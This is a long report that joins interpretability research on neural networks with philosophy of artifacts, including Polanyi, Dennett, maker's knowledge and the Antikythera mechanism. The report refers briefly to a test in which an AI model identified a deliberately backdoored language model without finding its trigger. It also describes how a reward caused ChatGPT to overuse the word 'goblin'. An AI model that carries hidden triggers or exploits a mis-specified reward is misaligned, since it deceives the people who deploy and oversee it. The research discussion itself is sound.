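# Whether opaque learned systems can be understood without knowledge held by their designers

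## What do the makers of a neural network know about it, and what do they not know?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the function does well on examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and the strongest Go programs all use these networks. Their makers choose the structure, the examples and the score to improve, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, so no design document describes it. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. It is a kind of reverse engineering, which means working out how a thing functions by studying the thing itself, without its plans.

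People who reverse engineer a lock or a radio can assume that somebody once knew how it worked. They can't assume this about a trained network, which raises the question of whether understanding a made thing requires the knowledge that went into making it. An interpreter might well need some relevant knowledge, such as mathematics or familiarity with the task, without needing the makers' own knowledge. Distinguishing these two requirements takes a fairly exact account of what the makers know.

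### Weights, activations and training

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describe a network small enough to count, which sorts images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 points, or 784 brightness values. These feed a layer of 32 units, which feeds another layer of 32, which feeds ten outputs, one for each digit. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed simple function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, unit *j* computes

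*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ).

The *w*'s and *b*'s are the network's 26,506 weights (strictly, the *b*'s are "biases"), which stay fixed once training ends. The *a*'s are activations, 74 temporary numbers that the computer recalculates for each image. The largest of the ten outputs is the network's answer. Anyone with the file can read every weight and, for any image, every activation. Language models work similarly, but with billions of weights, pieces of text in place of pixels, and an extra operation called attention, which brings information from earlier in the text to the point where the network uses it.

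Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a small batch of images through the network and measures how wrong the answers are with a formula called the loss, *L*. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the computer moves every weight a little that way:

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η is a small step size. This is gradient descent. Repeated over 60,000 images, it gave a network that classified 96.7% of the test images correctly. At no point did anyone decide what a particular weight was for. For large models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, developers first train on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, and then refine the result, partly by rewarding the outputs they want.

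To make an ordinary text editor close quotation marks, a programmer writes a line that stores the opening mark and a line that prints the same mark at the end, and can explain why each is there. The makers of a neural network also write some code they can explain this way. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines perfectly well. But training produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording report that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how those weights do the job.

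Neural networks are hard to understand because of how training sets their weights, not because they are made of weights. GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, can write out the weights of a small network directly, without training. Goworek and colleagues examined one that it wrote for Breakout, a game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four work out the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Two language models, each working alone, used the weights and the rules of the game to translate the network back into Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A Breakout network trained in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, most of them tiny, and has no plan behind it to recover. Astra's hand-set networks were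 only about 50% accurate on handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat program to write down. Training works better on such tasks, which is why people accept networks that are hard to understand.

### Four kinds of designer knowledge

In this report, designer knowledge means what the makers of a thing know about its purpose, its operational principle, the history of its making, and the role of each part. "Operational principle" is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for the way a machine's parts work together to achieve its purpose, as a patent would state it. For example, the designer of a door lock knows that it keeps out people without the key, that the cuts in the key lift a row of pins to the height at which the cylinder can turn, how the design developed through drawings and failed prototypes, and that a particular spring pushes its pin back down.

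A network's makers know what they wanted it to do, and they wrote the score that stands in for that goal. However, the score can fail to match what they wanted, and they may not notice. They also know the network's history, including its code, data, structure and rewards, but they often don't know which part of that history had which effect.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew in later models. Staff found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared training outputs that contained creature words such as "goblin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage nerdiness favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.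 The habit had also spread to answers given without that personality.

The company had set the reward itself and held the records, but it still had to investigate its own product. Outsiders without the reward signal and the training data could hardly have traced the cause, so the makers' records were valuable evidence. But the records didn't reveal the cause until somebody ran the comparisons. The inquiry identified a cause in training, but not which weights and activations made the model mention goblins.

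The makers of a neural network know very little about its operational principle. Lillicrap and Kording admit that they can point to the weights and the elementary operations but cannot otherwise say how a network tells a cat from a dog. Makers know little more about the function of each part. They can give the position, connections and arithmetic of any unit, or neuron, but not its function. Most neurons in an ordinary network seem to perform many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

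For this reason researchers look for parts other than single units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a pattern spread over many units. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find. It adopts three conditions for a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the input. If a researcher inserts the pattern while the network processes an input that lacks the property, the network should become more likely to treat the input as having it.

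A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that together carry out one task. OpenAI found a clear one by training small language models on Python code with the vast majority of the weights forced to zero, then pruning away everything not needed for the task above, closing a string with the right quotation mark. In this circuit, one early neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another separates single marks from double. A later attention operation finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This is the programmer's two-line method, but the model learned it in training. The circuit still works without the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task if these few connections are removed.

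The example shows that people can discover the role of a part, and even an operational principle, that no designer ever knew. It is unclear how far this generalises. OpenAI had trained these models to be easy to analyse, they are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and large parts of them remain unexplained.

### Why full access falls short

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the situation a "peculiar reversal" of the sciences. A physicist observes the weather and looks for equations that describe it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the exact, complete equations and runs experiments to find out what they compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what is unknown using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that one can study an information-processing machine at three levels: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it,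 and the physical implementation. For a neural network, people know essentially everything about the implementation and something about the goal, but they don't know the algorithm that connects them.

People may be unable to explain why a finished network gives a particular output for a given input, or how the training data led to its weights. Philosophers call the first failure inference-opacity and the second training-opacity, and either can occur without the other. Size alone can make a decision tree, a nested set of if-then questions, inference-opaque. In a tree with a million branches, each branch may follow from a simple count over the data, so its origin is clear, yet nobody can hold the whole tree in mind and say why in general it decides as it does. A network with only two weights can still be training-opaque if its training is sensitive to order. Anyone can follow its arithmetic,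 but the final values depend on thousands of small corrections made in a random order, which the makers may not have recorded.

A network's training history can be excellent evidence about how it works, as the goblins suggest, but it cannot be part of what there is to explain about how the network turns a given input into an output. Suppose that, by extreme luck, randomly drawn starting weights exactly matched the values that training would have reached. That network would work in the same way as the trained one, despite having no training history.

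Some philosophers would object to calling any of this a lack of explanation. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. If a phenomenon follows deductively from a law and some facts, it still follows when one replaces the law with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it. The explanation is unwieldy but still an explanation. On this view, the weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic already explain a network's output, but complexity makes that explanation harder to understand. Interpretation then means turning one explanation into another that people understand better. This seems right as a point about the word "explanation", but the network is still just as hard to understand in practice. In what follows, explaining how a network works means giving an account that a person can follow.

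### Understanding as a short, faithful summary

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose that to reverse engineer a system is to summarise it faithfully. Their proposal suggests a good working definition of understanding a system, which is to have a faithful summary much shorter than the system itself.

The demand for brevity rules out a perfect copy. A copy of the digit network has the same 26,506 weights as the original, so it is just as baffling. A simulation is no better, since it answers each question by running the system again. Machine-learning researchers can already fully simulate any network whose weights they have, and they could do so when they started asking for explanations. The summary must also be one that people can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but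 generally no more enlightening.

A faithful summary of a system must capture how it works internally as well as what it outputs. Consider two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. One adds them in turn, and the other computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 for 100, so a summary that mentions only inputs and outputs fits both equally well. Interfering with the programs reveals the difference. If the first is made to skip the number 7, its answer drops by 7, but the second has no step at which to skip a number. Gurushankar and Grover build this kind of interference into their definition, which requires that a summary enable its holder to work out the smallest set of internal changes that would turn the system's present behaviour into some other chosen behaviour. They insist on the smallest set because otherwise someone could replace the whole system and claim to have understood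 the old one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead require that the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer closely match the network's real activations.

The definition does not guarantee that a short summary exists. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but Lillicrap and Kording observe that three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks trained on messy real-world data are more like Go. Understanding in this sense also comes in degrees. Someone may have a short, accurate account of how a model closes quotation marks without having one for anything else it does.

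### Recognising a machine and explaining it

An investigator may have to recognise that a thing is a machine rather than a natural object or a heap of parts, then recognise what it does, and then explain how it works. It is possible to succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next.

Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could identify a network from its weights without fully understanding what the network did. They showed Astra the bare weights of four game-playing networks, with no means of running them, and it named the right game every time. Its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained a network on Whac-A-Mole, where the player must walk to a mole and hit it. Astra named that game in all three runs, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. It had worked mainly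 from the first layer, where the weights form a rough map of where objects appear on the board. A person can see much the same map in a simple heatmap. In a separate test, Astra picked out a deliberately corrupted language model from a pair in all ten runs, but it never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour.

These tests also show how much an investigator usually knows before starting. Astra had a description of the grid and the kinds of object on it. A researcher who studies the inside of a language model knows that it is a machine and that its makers trained it to predict text. Polanyi's best-known claim about machines is that a complete physical and chemical description of an object would not reveal that it is a machine. Finding a circuit in a network does not refute this claim, because the researcher already knew that the object was a network.

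## Can a machine be recognised from a complete physical description?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew the position and velocity of every particle in the universe, along with the forces between them, and could calculate everything to come. Scientists agreed that nobody could collect the data or do the sums. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) objected instead that someone who had all of this would still lack most of what people want to know. Machines would disappear from such a complete description, and so would the chance of throwing a six, because exact knowledge of the throw would settle the result.

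### From the laws of physics to the patent

Polanyi grants Laplace, for the sake of argument, that all of physics and chemistry follows from the complete list of particles. He then considers a watch. Its materials, the shapes of its parts and the way they fit together describe it fully. But the laws of physics hold for all solids, whatever their material or shape, including the watch, the same watch flattened with a hammer, and a pebble. So nobody can derive from those laws that a piece of metal should have the shape of a cog.

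In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi (1968) calls the arrangement of a machine's parts a boundary condition, a term from physics for a condition under which physical laws operate but which they do not determine. For example, Galileo chose the angle of the slope he rolled balls down, and the laws of mechanics then governed how they rolled.

Physical laws do not determine how a machine's parts are arranged, but a complete physical description includes that arrangement anyway. To conclude that a machine cannot be recognised from such a description, Polanyi also needs to show that someone could know the whole arrangement and still not know what kind of thing it was, so the rest of his argument is about kinds.

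An atom-by-atom description of one steam engine fits only that engine. Others differ in size, materials and many other ways, but they are all steam engines because they share an operational principle. A patent states this principle because it has to cover every machine that works in the same way, including those that nobody has built yet. The principle uses the laws of thermodynamics but cannot be derived from them, because they are compatible with every other way of using them. Polanyi concludes that physics and chemistry "cannot even identify a machine as a machine", let alone explain how it works, and that doing so takes engineering.

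### The broken engine and the printed page

Polanyi observes that a court given the operational principle of a steam engine can decide whether an object is one, even if the object no longer runs. If an engine's cylinder is cracked, for example, steam escapes through the crack and the piston doesn't move. The steam still expands as thermodynamics requires, so only someone who knows that it should push the piston can say that the engine is broken.

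The philosopher David Agler notes in *What Engineers Can Do but Physicists Can't* that Polanyi thought engineering could not ultimately explain why a machine had failed. An engineer knows what an engine's cylinder was supposed to do, but physics and chemistry are needed to explain why the metal gave way.

Sometimes the purpose of a device decides what it is. Polanyi recalls a dispute between two lamp manufacturers, Philips and United Incandescent Lamps, over whether the newly invented sodium lamp was a "neon light" under an agreement between them. An important argument against counting it as one was that people use sodium lamps to light their surroundings, whereas neon lights are meant to be looked at. A chemist can easily tell sodium from neon, but can't determine from chemistry whether the difference matters to the agreement.

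Polanyi compares the machine with a printed page. Printing relies on the chemistry of ink and paper, yet no chemical analysis would reveal that the object was a printed page, or what was on it. In the 1968 paper, he explains that marks can carry a message only if chemistry does not determine their order. A crystal's atoms are highly ordered, but only because that order is the most stable one, so the crystal can store almost no information. Ink sticks to paper equally well in any order of letters. Polanyi adds that a page may also be a jumble of words. Calculating how improbable an arrangement is therefore shows how much information it could carry, but not whether it carries any.

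Polanyi's weakest claim is that no human being could look at a list of a frog's atoms and see that it was a frog. He supports it with facts about perception. A pattern vanishes under a strong magnifying glass, and, in an example from the later paper, pilots can see the traces of prehistoric sites that people on the ground have walked over for centuries. But these are limits on what people can take in, and a better presentation can overcome them. A computer could turn the list of atoms into a picture, and a child would recognise the frog. This objection does not apply to the steam engine argument, which concerns concepts, because a picture of an engine helps only a viewer who already has some idea of what engines do.

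### Bolts made to a standard

The philosopher Tihamér Margitay has raised the most detailed objections to this view, and several philosophers replied in *Tradition & Discovery*, the journal of the Polanyi Society. One objection is that industrial standards specify nuts and bolts by their dimensions and chemical composition, so an inspector with a gauge and a laboratory can pick out the right bolts without knowing what bolts are for. If that counts as identifying them, people can identify at least some manufactured things from a physical description alone.

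Margitay also argues that a concept's absence from physics proves little. The physics of moving particles has no concept of heat, but physicists found a principle that links heat to the particles' average kinetic energy, and could then derive the older theory of heat from the newer one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a similar point at a 1967 symposium with Polanyi, arguing that a term can be missing from the lower-level laws even though those laws explain the higher-level ones.

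Agler considers the reply that a bolt is not really a machine, since Polanyi usually had in mind things with several interacting parts, such as clocks and locomotives, but admits that it seems a little ad hoc. Kertész gives a better reply in *On Margitay's Notion of Reduction by Definition*. A standard lets people pick out bolts, but it does not explain why these particular sizes and alloys belong on one list. Nothing in physics unites them, and they are listed together because whoever drew up the list already knew what bolts do. Heat is different, because physicists found a single physical quantity that matches the higher-level concept. Lowney, in *From Epistemology to Ontology to Epistemontology*, likewise suspects that a physical specification works only because knowledge of the purpose went into writing it.

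This reply seems right, but it leaves a narrower claim than Polanyi's. People can sort machines by a purely physical test if someone who understood the machines devised the test, even if that person didn't make them. A committee that writes a standard for bolts has to know what bolts are for, but it need not know how the factory made a particular bolt.

### Does the design control the machine?

Polanyi went further in 1968, arguing that a machine is under "dual control". The laws of nature control its material, and the principle of its design controls the boundary conditions that those laws leave open. He thought the same was true of living things, and concluded that neither machines nor living things can be reduced to physics and chemistry.

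The critics have much the stronger case here. Margitay argues that physical theories are complete, in the sense that a system's later physical states follow from its earlier state and the laws. He distinguishes this claim about theories from the metaphysical doctrine that physical events have only physical causes. If physical theories are complete in this sense, the state of a watch's springs and wheels settles how its hands will move, and the design has nothing left to control. The solar system also has a definite structure, which Polanyi was content to leave to physics, and Margitay sees no reason to treat a watch differently.

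Polanyi tried to distinguish machines from other things that impose boundaries. A saucepan and a test tube impose them too, he says, but the cook is interested in the soup and the chemist in the reaction. In a machine, we are interested in the boundaries themselves, as we are in a player's strategy in chess. He groups geology and astronomy with the test tube. But he concedes that a boundary can sometimes change from one type to the other when we shift our attention. This weakens his argument, because if the difference depends on what an observer finds interesting, it can hardly be a second influence on how a machine's metal moves.

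Lowney answers that a watch, unlike a solar system, has standards of proper functioning. This is a good account of what makes the watch a machine, but it doesn't identify any effect of the design beyond what the springs already produce. Kertész defends Polanyi on the bolts but accepts that the argument from boundary conditions fails.

The argument about recognition does not need dual control. A physicist might predict everything a steam engine will do in the next hour, including turning the wheel, rattling the pipes and warming the floor. The prediction would not show that turning the wheel is the engine's purpose.

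### Whose concepts does the interpreter need?

Someone interpreting a machine needs concepts that are not part of physics, such as purpose, function and failure, and some knowledge of how devices can work. It does not follow that any of this must come from the machine's maker.

The patent records what an inventor knew, but it is useful to the court because it is general. A judge can apply it to an engine built abroad by somebody who never heard of the inventor, and a competent engineer who took that engine apart could have written much the same description. Polanyi's own wording allows for this. Polanyi writes that the layout of a machine is meaningless "until we guess how the device works, and for what ...", and anyone with the right background can make that guess.

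Against this, Polanyi's idea of a machine does involve a maker, since he describes machines as things that people shape to serve a possible human purpose. Agler develops this into a separate argument, which does not depend on how many physical forms a machine can take. Imagine two objects that are physically identical. People invented one of them and use it, while the other came together by chance in a world without intelligent life. Intuitively only one is a machine, yet a physicist who examined the pair would find no difference. (A description of their surroundings would differ, but somebody would still have to recognise the people in it and what they were doing.)

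If Agler is right, at least one fact about a machine, that somebody made it for a purpose, cannot be found by examining the object. How much an interpreter loses depends on the question. The two objects would run identically, and an engineer who worked out how heat turned a wheel in one would have worked it out for the other. This resembles the case of the network whose random starting weights happen to match the trained ones. The engineer could not learn the history or intended use of either object from the object itself, and philosophers disagree about how far the maker determines that use.

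### A table of weights

Polanyi's examples were engines, pages and frogs. Extending his argument to neural networks is an application of it and not something he claimed.

In a learned network, arithmetic takes the place of physics. The rules of addition and multiplication hold for every table of numbers, trained or random, so they cannot distinguish a useful table from a useless one. Many different tables also do the same job. In the small digit network with two inner layers of 32 units, swapping two units within a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. The units in each layer can be ordered in 32! ways, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, so the two layers together allow roughly 7 × 10⁷⁰ tables for a single classifier.

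Margitay could fairly reply that this variety is harmless, because all these tables are related by a short mathematical rule about swapping units, a rule that doesn't involve digits. Networks with different numbers of layers, trained from different random starts, are a harder case. They may have no simple numerical property in common, and they form one class because they all read digits. Kertész describes this situation, in which the members of a class belong together only from the point of view of somebody who knows what they do.

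A network can also be broken, like the engine. Suppose someone alters a few weights and the network now reads every 7 as a 1. Its arithmetic is still correct. To call the result a fault, one has to know that the network is for reading digits, and the table does not include this. It doesn't even show that the eighth output stands for "7". An investigator could soon work that out by feeding in some images, but only if they already knew what a 7 looks like. The makers had this knowledge too, but nobody needs to get it from them.

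With larger systems it can be unclear which purpose to judge by. ChatGPT's goblins were a success by the standard of the reward OpenAI had set up for nerdiness, but a defect given what the company wanted. Someone who knew every weight in the model and exactly how the goblins came about would still have to choose a standard before calling them a success or a defect. The makers can help here by saying what they wanted.

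### Functions that nobody conceived

One might doubt that a trained network has an operational principle, because nobody thought of the procedure inside it, whereas a steam engine works on a principle that somebody thought of.

Polanyi's remarks on physiology suggest that a system can be understood without knowledge held by a designer. He describes physiology as the study of the operational principles by which living things survive and propagate themselves. Physiologists define organs by what they contribute to keeping the organism alive, and a part of the body puzzles them until someone discovers how it benefits the whole. They have no designer to consult and do not need to settle how an organ arose. Polanyi did not believe that physical and chemical processes could have produced such mechanisms through evolution, but he kept that question out of his conclusions because, he argued, physiology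 is not a theory of evolution. He likewise called the evolutionary origin of DNA irrelevant to whether it can function as a code.

For a trained network, the nearest equivalent of staying alive is keeping the loss low, so a part has a function if it helps keep the loss low. The circuit that closes quotation marks fits this description well, and one could state its method in a patent. The patent would cover other networks with quite different weights, and it would explain what counts as a failure, such as copying the wrong mark.

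A defender of Polanyi could point out that people chose the training examples and the score, so the purpose, at least, came from outside. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero has criticised Polanyi for assuming that an outside agent always imposes the organisation of complex things. Agler, in *Emergence from Within and Without*, thinks this is a fair criticism of what Polanyi said about machines but not of his view of organisms, whose organisation he took to develop largely from within.

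The laser, one of Agler's examples, is a helpful model for training a network. Engineers set up the conditions by providing mirrors and a source of energy. The excited atoms then emit light, which makes other atoms more likely to emit light of the same wavelength, until one wave dominates. Similarly, a network's makers choose its purpose and set up the training that produces its weights, but they do not design the resulting mechanism.

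The comparison with physiology does not guarantee that every part of a network has a function, or that its operational principles are few and short. It does suggest that the hardest things to explain will be those a model does that nobody has noticed yet, because researchers have no observed behaviour to start from. Polanyi observes that we can usually start from a whole and analyse it into parts, but may be unable to put the parts together to find out what they jointly mean. A physiologist can watch an animal breathe before looking for the organ responsible, and the researchers who found the quotation circuit also began with a task they could see the model perform.

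## Must the interpreter know what the maker knew?

Physiologists have no designer to consult. When a thing does have a designer, an old philosophical tradition holds that this person knows it in a way nobody else can. The best-known version comes from the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico, who argued in 1710 that a mind fully knows only what it has made. On this view, mathematicians can be certain about geometry because they construct its figures, but only God fully knows nature, because God made it. Vico later added that people can understand laws and nations because people made them.

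### What Alice knows about the coffee

The tradition left it unclear what a maker knows that other people don't. Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, tries to clarify this with very simple examples. Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee. Bob can learn that the coffee is sweet only by tasting it or asking her, but Alice knows without tasting it, because she sweetened it. If they play chess by correspondence, she can know that a pawn on Bob's board has moved two squares without seeing the board, because she made the move.

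Once Bob has tasted the coffee, he and Alice have the same information, but according to Floridi they justify it differently. Alice relies neither on observation nor on pure reasoning, so Floridi coins the term *ab anteriori* for truths that a person can know by acting on the world to make them true.

If maker's knowledge amounts to this, an interpreter loses little by lacking it, since Bob can taste the coffee. Such knowledge also covers only what the maker did deliberately. Alice knows that she sweetened the coffee, but she may have no idea how sugar dissolves. Similarly, the makers of the digit network know how many layers it has because they chose the number, but they don't have this kind of knowledge of how it distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

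### Woks, snow-coasters and cups

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, gives the maker a larger role, arguing that makers' intentions help to settle what kind of thing an artifact is. Shape and physical capacities aren't enough to classify an artifact, since a metal snow-coaster can share both with a wok without being one, and a broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver after losing its capacities. Classifying things by their intended use works better, but it fails for a chair that its maker meant only for show, which is still a chair.

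Thomasson concludes that a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if somebody with a definite idea of that kind tried to make one and largely succeeded. A potter whose clay flies off the wheel has not made a cup, but one whose cup has a hole in its base has made a bad cup. The maker's idea of the kind must also largely match that of some group of earlier makers, if there were any.

It follows that makers cannot be massively wrong about what it takes to be the kind of thing they make, although everyone else can, including archaeologists. Some philosophers object that even makers could be wrong. In their example, aliens produced all the world's pencils as monitoring devices and tricked people into believing that humans had made the pencils for writing. Thomasson replies that in this case the people were not the makers, and the aliens knew what they had made.

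In *Artifacts*, Koslicki (2018) objects that accounts like Thomasson's exaggerate the power of human intentions. But even if Thomasson is right, the makers' advantage is narrow. A potter has to know what a cup is, but need not know why clay hardens in a kiln. Someone who dug up the cup could learn more about the clay than the potter knew and still be wrong about whether people drank from the cup.

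### The inventor as another user

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, denies that makers have final authority over what their products are for. His argument relies on what he calls the design stance, one of three ways of understanding a system. Someone who takes the design stance asks what the system is for and expects it to do that. For example, they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set hour without knowing anything about its cogs. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, summarises the other two stances. People taking the physical stance look at how a system's parts physically interact, and people taking the intentional stance describe the system's beliefs and goals.

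Dennett grants that asking the designer what something is for usually works, but the answer is only evidence. Jones knows best what Jones's shopping list means. However, someone who tries to invent an alarm clock may produce something useful only as a paperweight. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and John von Neumann might have disowned word processing, but computers are still very good at it. An inventor is therefore "just another user", who usually knows more than other users but may not.

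Looking deeper into the maker's mind would not always help either. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and signalled that a runner was out while shouting "Safe!", and afterwards he couldn't say which he had meant. Even if someone had found a sentence in his brain recording the intention, that sentence would also have needed interpreting.

When the designer is unavailable, interpreters can ask what an object would be good for. Cathedral builders used a device called a cerce to build vaults, and the architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was movable staging. A later historian, John Fitchen, argued that as staging it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults do not have. He concluded that it was an adjustable template.

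This way of reasoning can easily mislead. By today's standards, old-fashioned flat-irons are much better as bookends than as irons. Someone who looked only for their best use would call them bookends and be unable to explain their handles. Bad design can also mislead, because a poor example of one tool can look like a good example of another. Some parts have no use at all. Much DNA apparently plays no role in building the organism, so a biologist who assumed that every stretch benefits the organism would search for benefits that don't exist.

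The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that one can always invent a story about why some feature of an organism is for the best. Dennett answers that such stories have consequences elsewhere, and that researchers learn most when a prediction fails. This seems right, but it means a feature's usefulness only suggests a hypothesis. We still have to test it against other evidence, as Fitchen could test his by looking at the vaults.

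In practice, interpreters use both function and intention. Vermaas and colleagues argue that the design stance is two stances, one that refers to a designer's intentions and one that does not, and that people use both to describe technical artifacts.

### The Antikythera mechanism

Dennett gives the example of a device of bronze gears from ancient Greece. He writes that it was almost certainly a planetarium, and that the proof is that it would have been a good one.

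Sponge divers found the device in a Roman-era shipwreck near the island of Antikythera. According to *An Antikythera Field Trip* (Sathishkumar, 2026), an archaeologist noticed a gear wheel in the corroded lump in 1902 and suggested that it might be an astronomical clock, but others thought such a machine was too advanced for its date. Scholars' beliefs about the makers hindered their understanding of the device.

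*A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) describes the evidence and proposes a full reconstruction. About a third of the device survives, in 82 fragments containing 30 gears. In 2005 researchers scanned the fragments with X-ray computed tomography, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. They could then count gear teeth and read lettering buried under the corrosion. Using this evidence, they explained the back of the machine, which predicted eclipses and reproduced the Moon's uneven speed. The front remained controversial because most of its parts are missing.

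The lettering helped a great deal. A user manual on the back cover described a display in which little spheres arranged in rings represented the planets. The front cover listed the planets' cycles, and in 2016 researchers reported finding the number 462 in the section on Venus.

Seen from Earth, Venus repeats its motion relative to the Sun about every 1.6 years. Babylonian astronomers counted 5 of these cycles in 8 years, which is inaccurate, and 720 in 1,151 years, which is very accurate but impractical for gears. Gears multiply and divide by their numbers of teeth, and 1,151 is prime, so one gear would need 1,151 teeth. The inscription points to a third ratio, 289 cycles in 462 years. It differs from the accurate Babylonian ratio by about three parts in a million, and both its numbers have small factors: 289 = 17 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11.

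One loose fragment, known as Fragment D, contains a gear with 63 teeth, and 63 shares the factors 3 and 7 with 462. Freeth and colleagues make it the last gear in a chain for Venus. A fixed gear with 51 teeth drives one with 44, which shares an axle with one of 34. That gear drives the 63-tooth gear through an intermediate gear, which changes the direction of turning but not the rate. The rate is

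(51/44) × (34/63) = 1,734/2,772 = 289/462.

The machine's main wheel carries the chain round once a year, so in 462 years the last gear turns 289 times relative to the wheel. The last gear is also the only surviving gear with a disk riveted to it. The disk is the right size to hold a pin that would reproduce the greatest distance Venus reaches from the Sun.

The inscriptions for the other planets, apart from Saturn, are unreadable, so Freeth and colleagues had to work out which cycles the designer would have chosen. They suggest that the designer added known cycles together until a usable one appeared. Adding the crude Babylonian cycle for Venus to twice the accurate one gives 1,445 cycles in 2,310 years, which reduces to 289 in 462. They then looked for cycles that were accurate, had small factors and allowed planets to share gears. For Mercury this gave 1,513 cycles in 480 years. Both 289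 and 1,513 are divisible by 17, so Venus and Mercury can share the 51-tooth gear. This is Dennett's method, tested against the inscriptions and the surviving metal.

Dennett was probably right about the planetarium but overstated the evidence for it. The historian Derek de Solla Price had suggested that lost gears showed the planets but had not tried to reconstruct them. The case became strong only when people could read the inscriptions.

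Much of the reconstruction is still conjecture. It has 69 gears, more than twice as many as survive, and there is no direct evidence of the gearing for Mars, Jupiter or Saturn. Freeth and colleagues also added a hand to show the lunar nodes, the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, because eclipses happen near them. They admit that no physical evidence shows the original had this hand, and they do not claim to have built a replica. But they were struck by how few designs could fit all the evidence.

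A tooth count alone does not settle a gear's function, and other researchers read some of the same evidence differently. *The Draconic gearing of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2021) assigns the 63-tooth gear to a mechanism for tracking the Moon's return to its nodes, rather than one for Venus.

Arguments from usefulness have also gone too far. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) argues that the original must have had a reminder dial, with four more gears, because people operating working models kept forgetting to move the calendar ring by one day every four years. But the makers left out many useful things, so a reminder's usefulness doesn't show that they built one. The paper also takes the ring to have 365 holes, for the Egyptian year. According to Ancient Origins' *30 Surviving Gears Show the Antikythera Mechanism Was an Ancient Analog Computer*, Woan and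 Bayley estimated 354 or 355, about the number of days in a lunar year.

Damage can look like design, too. Earlier researchers saw two gears in Fragment D, but Freeth and colleagues found only one, on an axle that had split. Szigety and Arenas, in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2025), simulated the device's triangular teeth and found that the shape alone hardly affected the pointers. But the gears would jam if the teeth were as badly placed as another researcher had reported, and one jammed pair stops the whole machine. The likely explanation, according to Ancient Origins, is that corrosion has exaggerated the errors. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a maker who put in so much effort built a machine that worked.

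The interpreters and the makers shared a lot of knowledge. The planets' cycles have barely changed, Babylonian texts preserve their periods, and historians know the Greek theories that explained the planets' motion by combining circles. The interpreters could also read some of the makers' own words, so they had some of the designers' knowledge to work from. But the surviving words did not include the gear trains, the layout or the reason for the 63 teeth, so the interpreters had to supply these themselves.

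### Can anyone revive a dead program?

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that nobody can understand a computer program without the knowledge its programmers had. In his view, the main thing programmers produce is a theory of the program, which exists only in their minds, rather than the program's text. He takes this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. By it he means the knowledge that enables people to do something well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

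His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated text, long discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. But several of its major proposals made no use of facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within that structure. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without such advice, the structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

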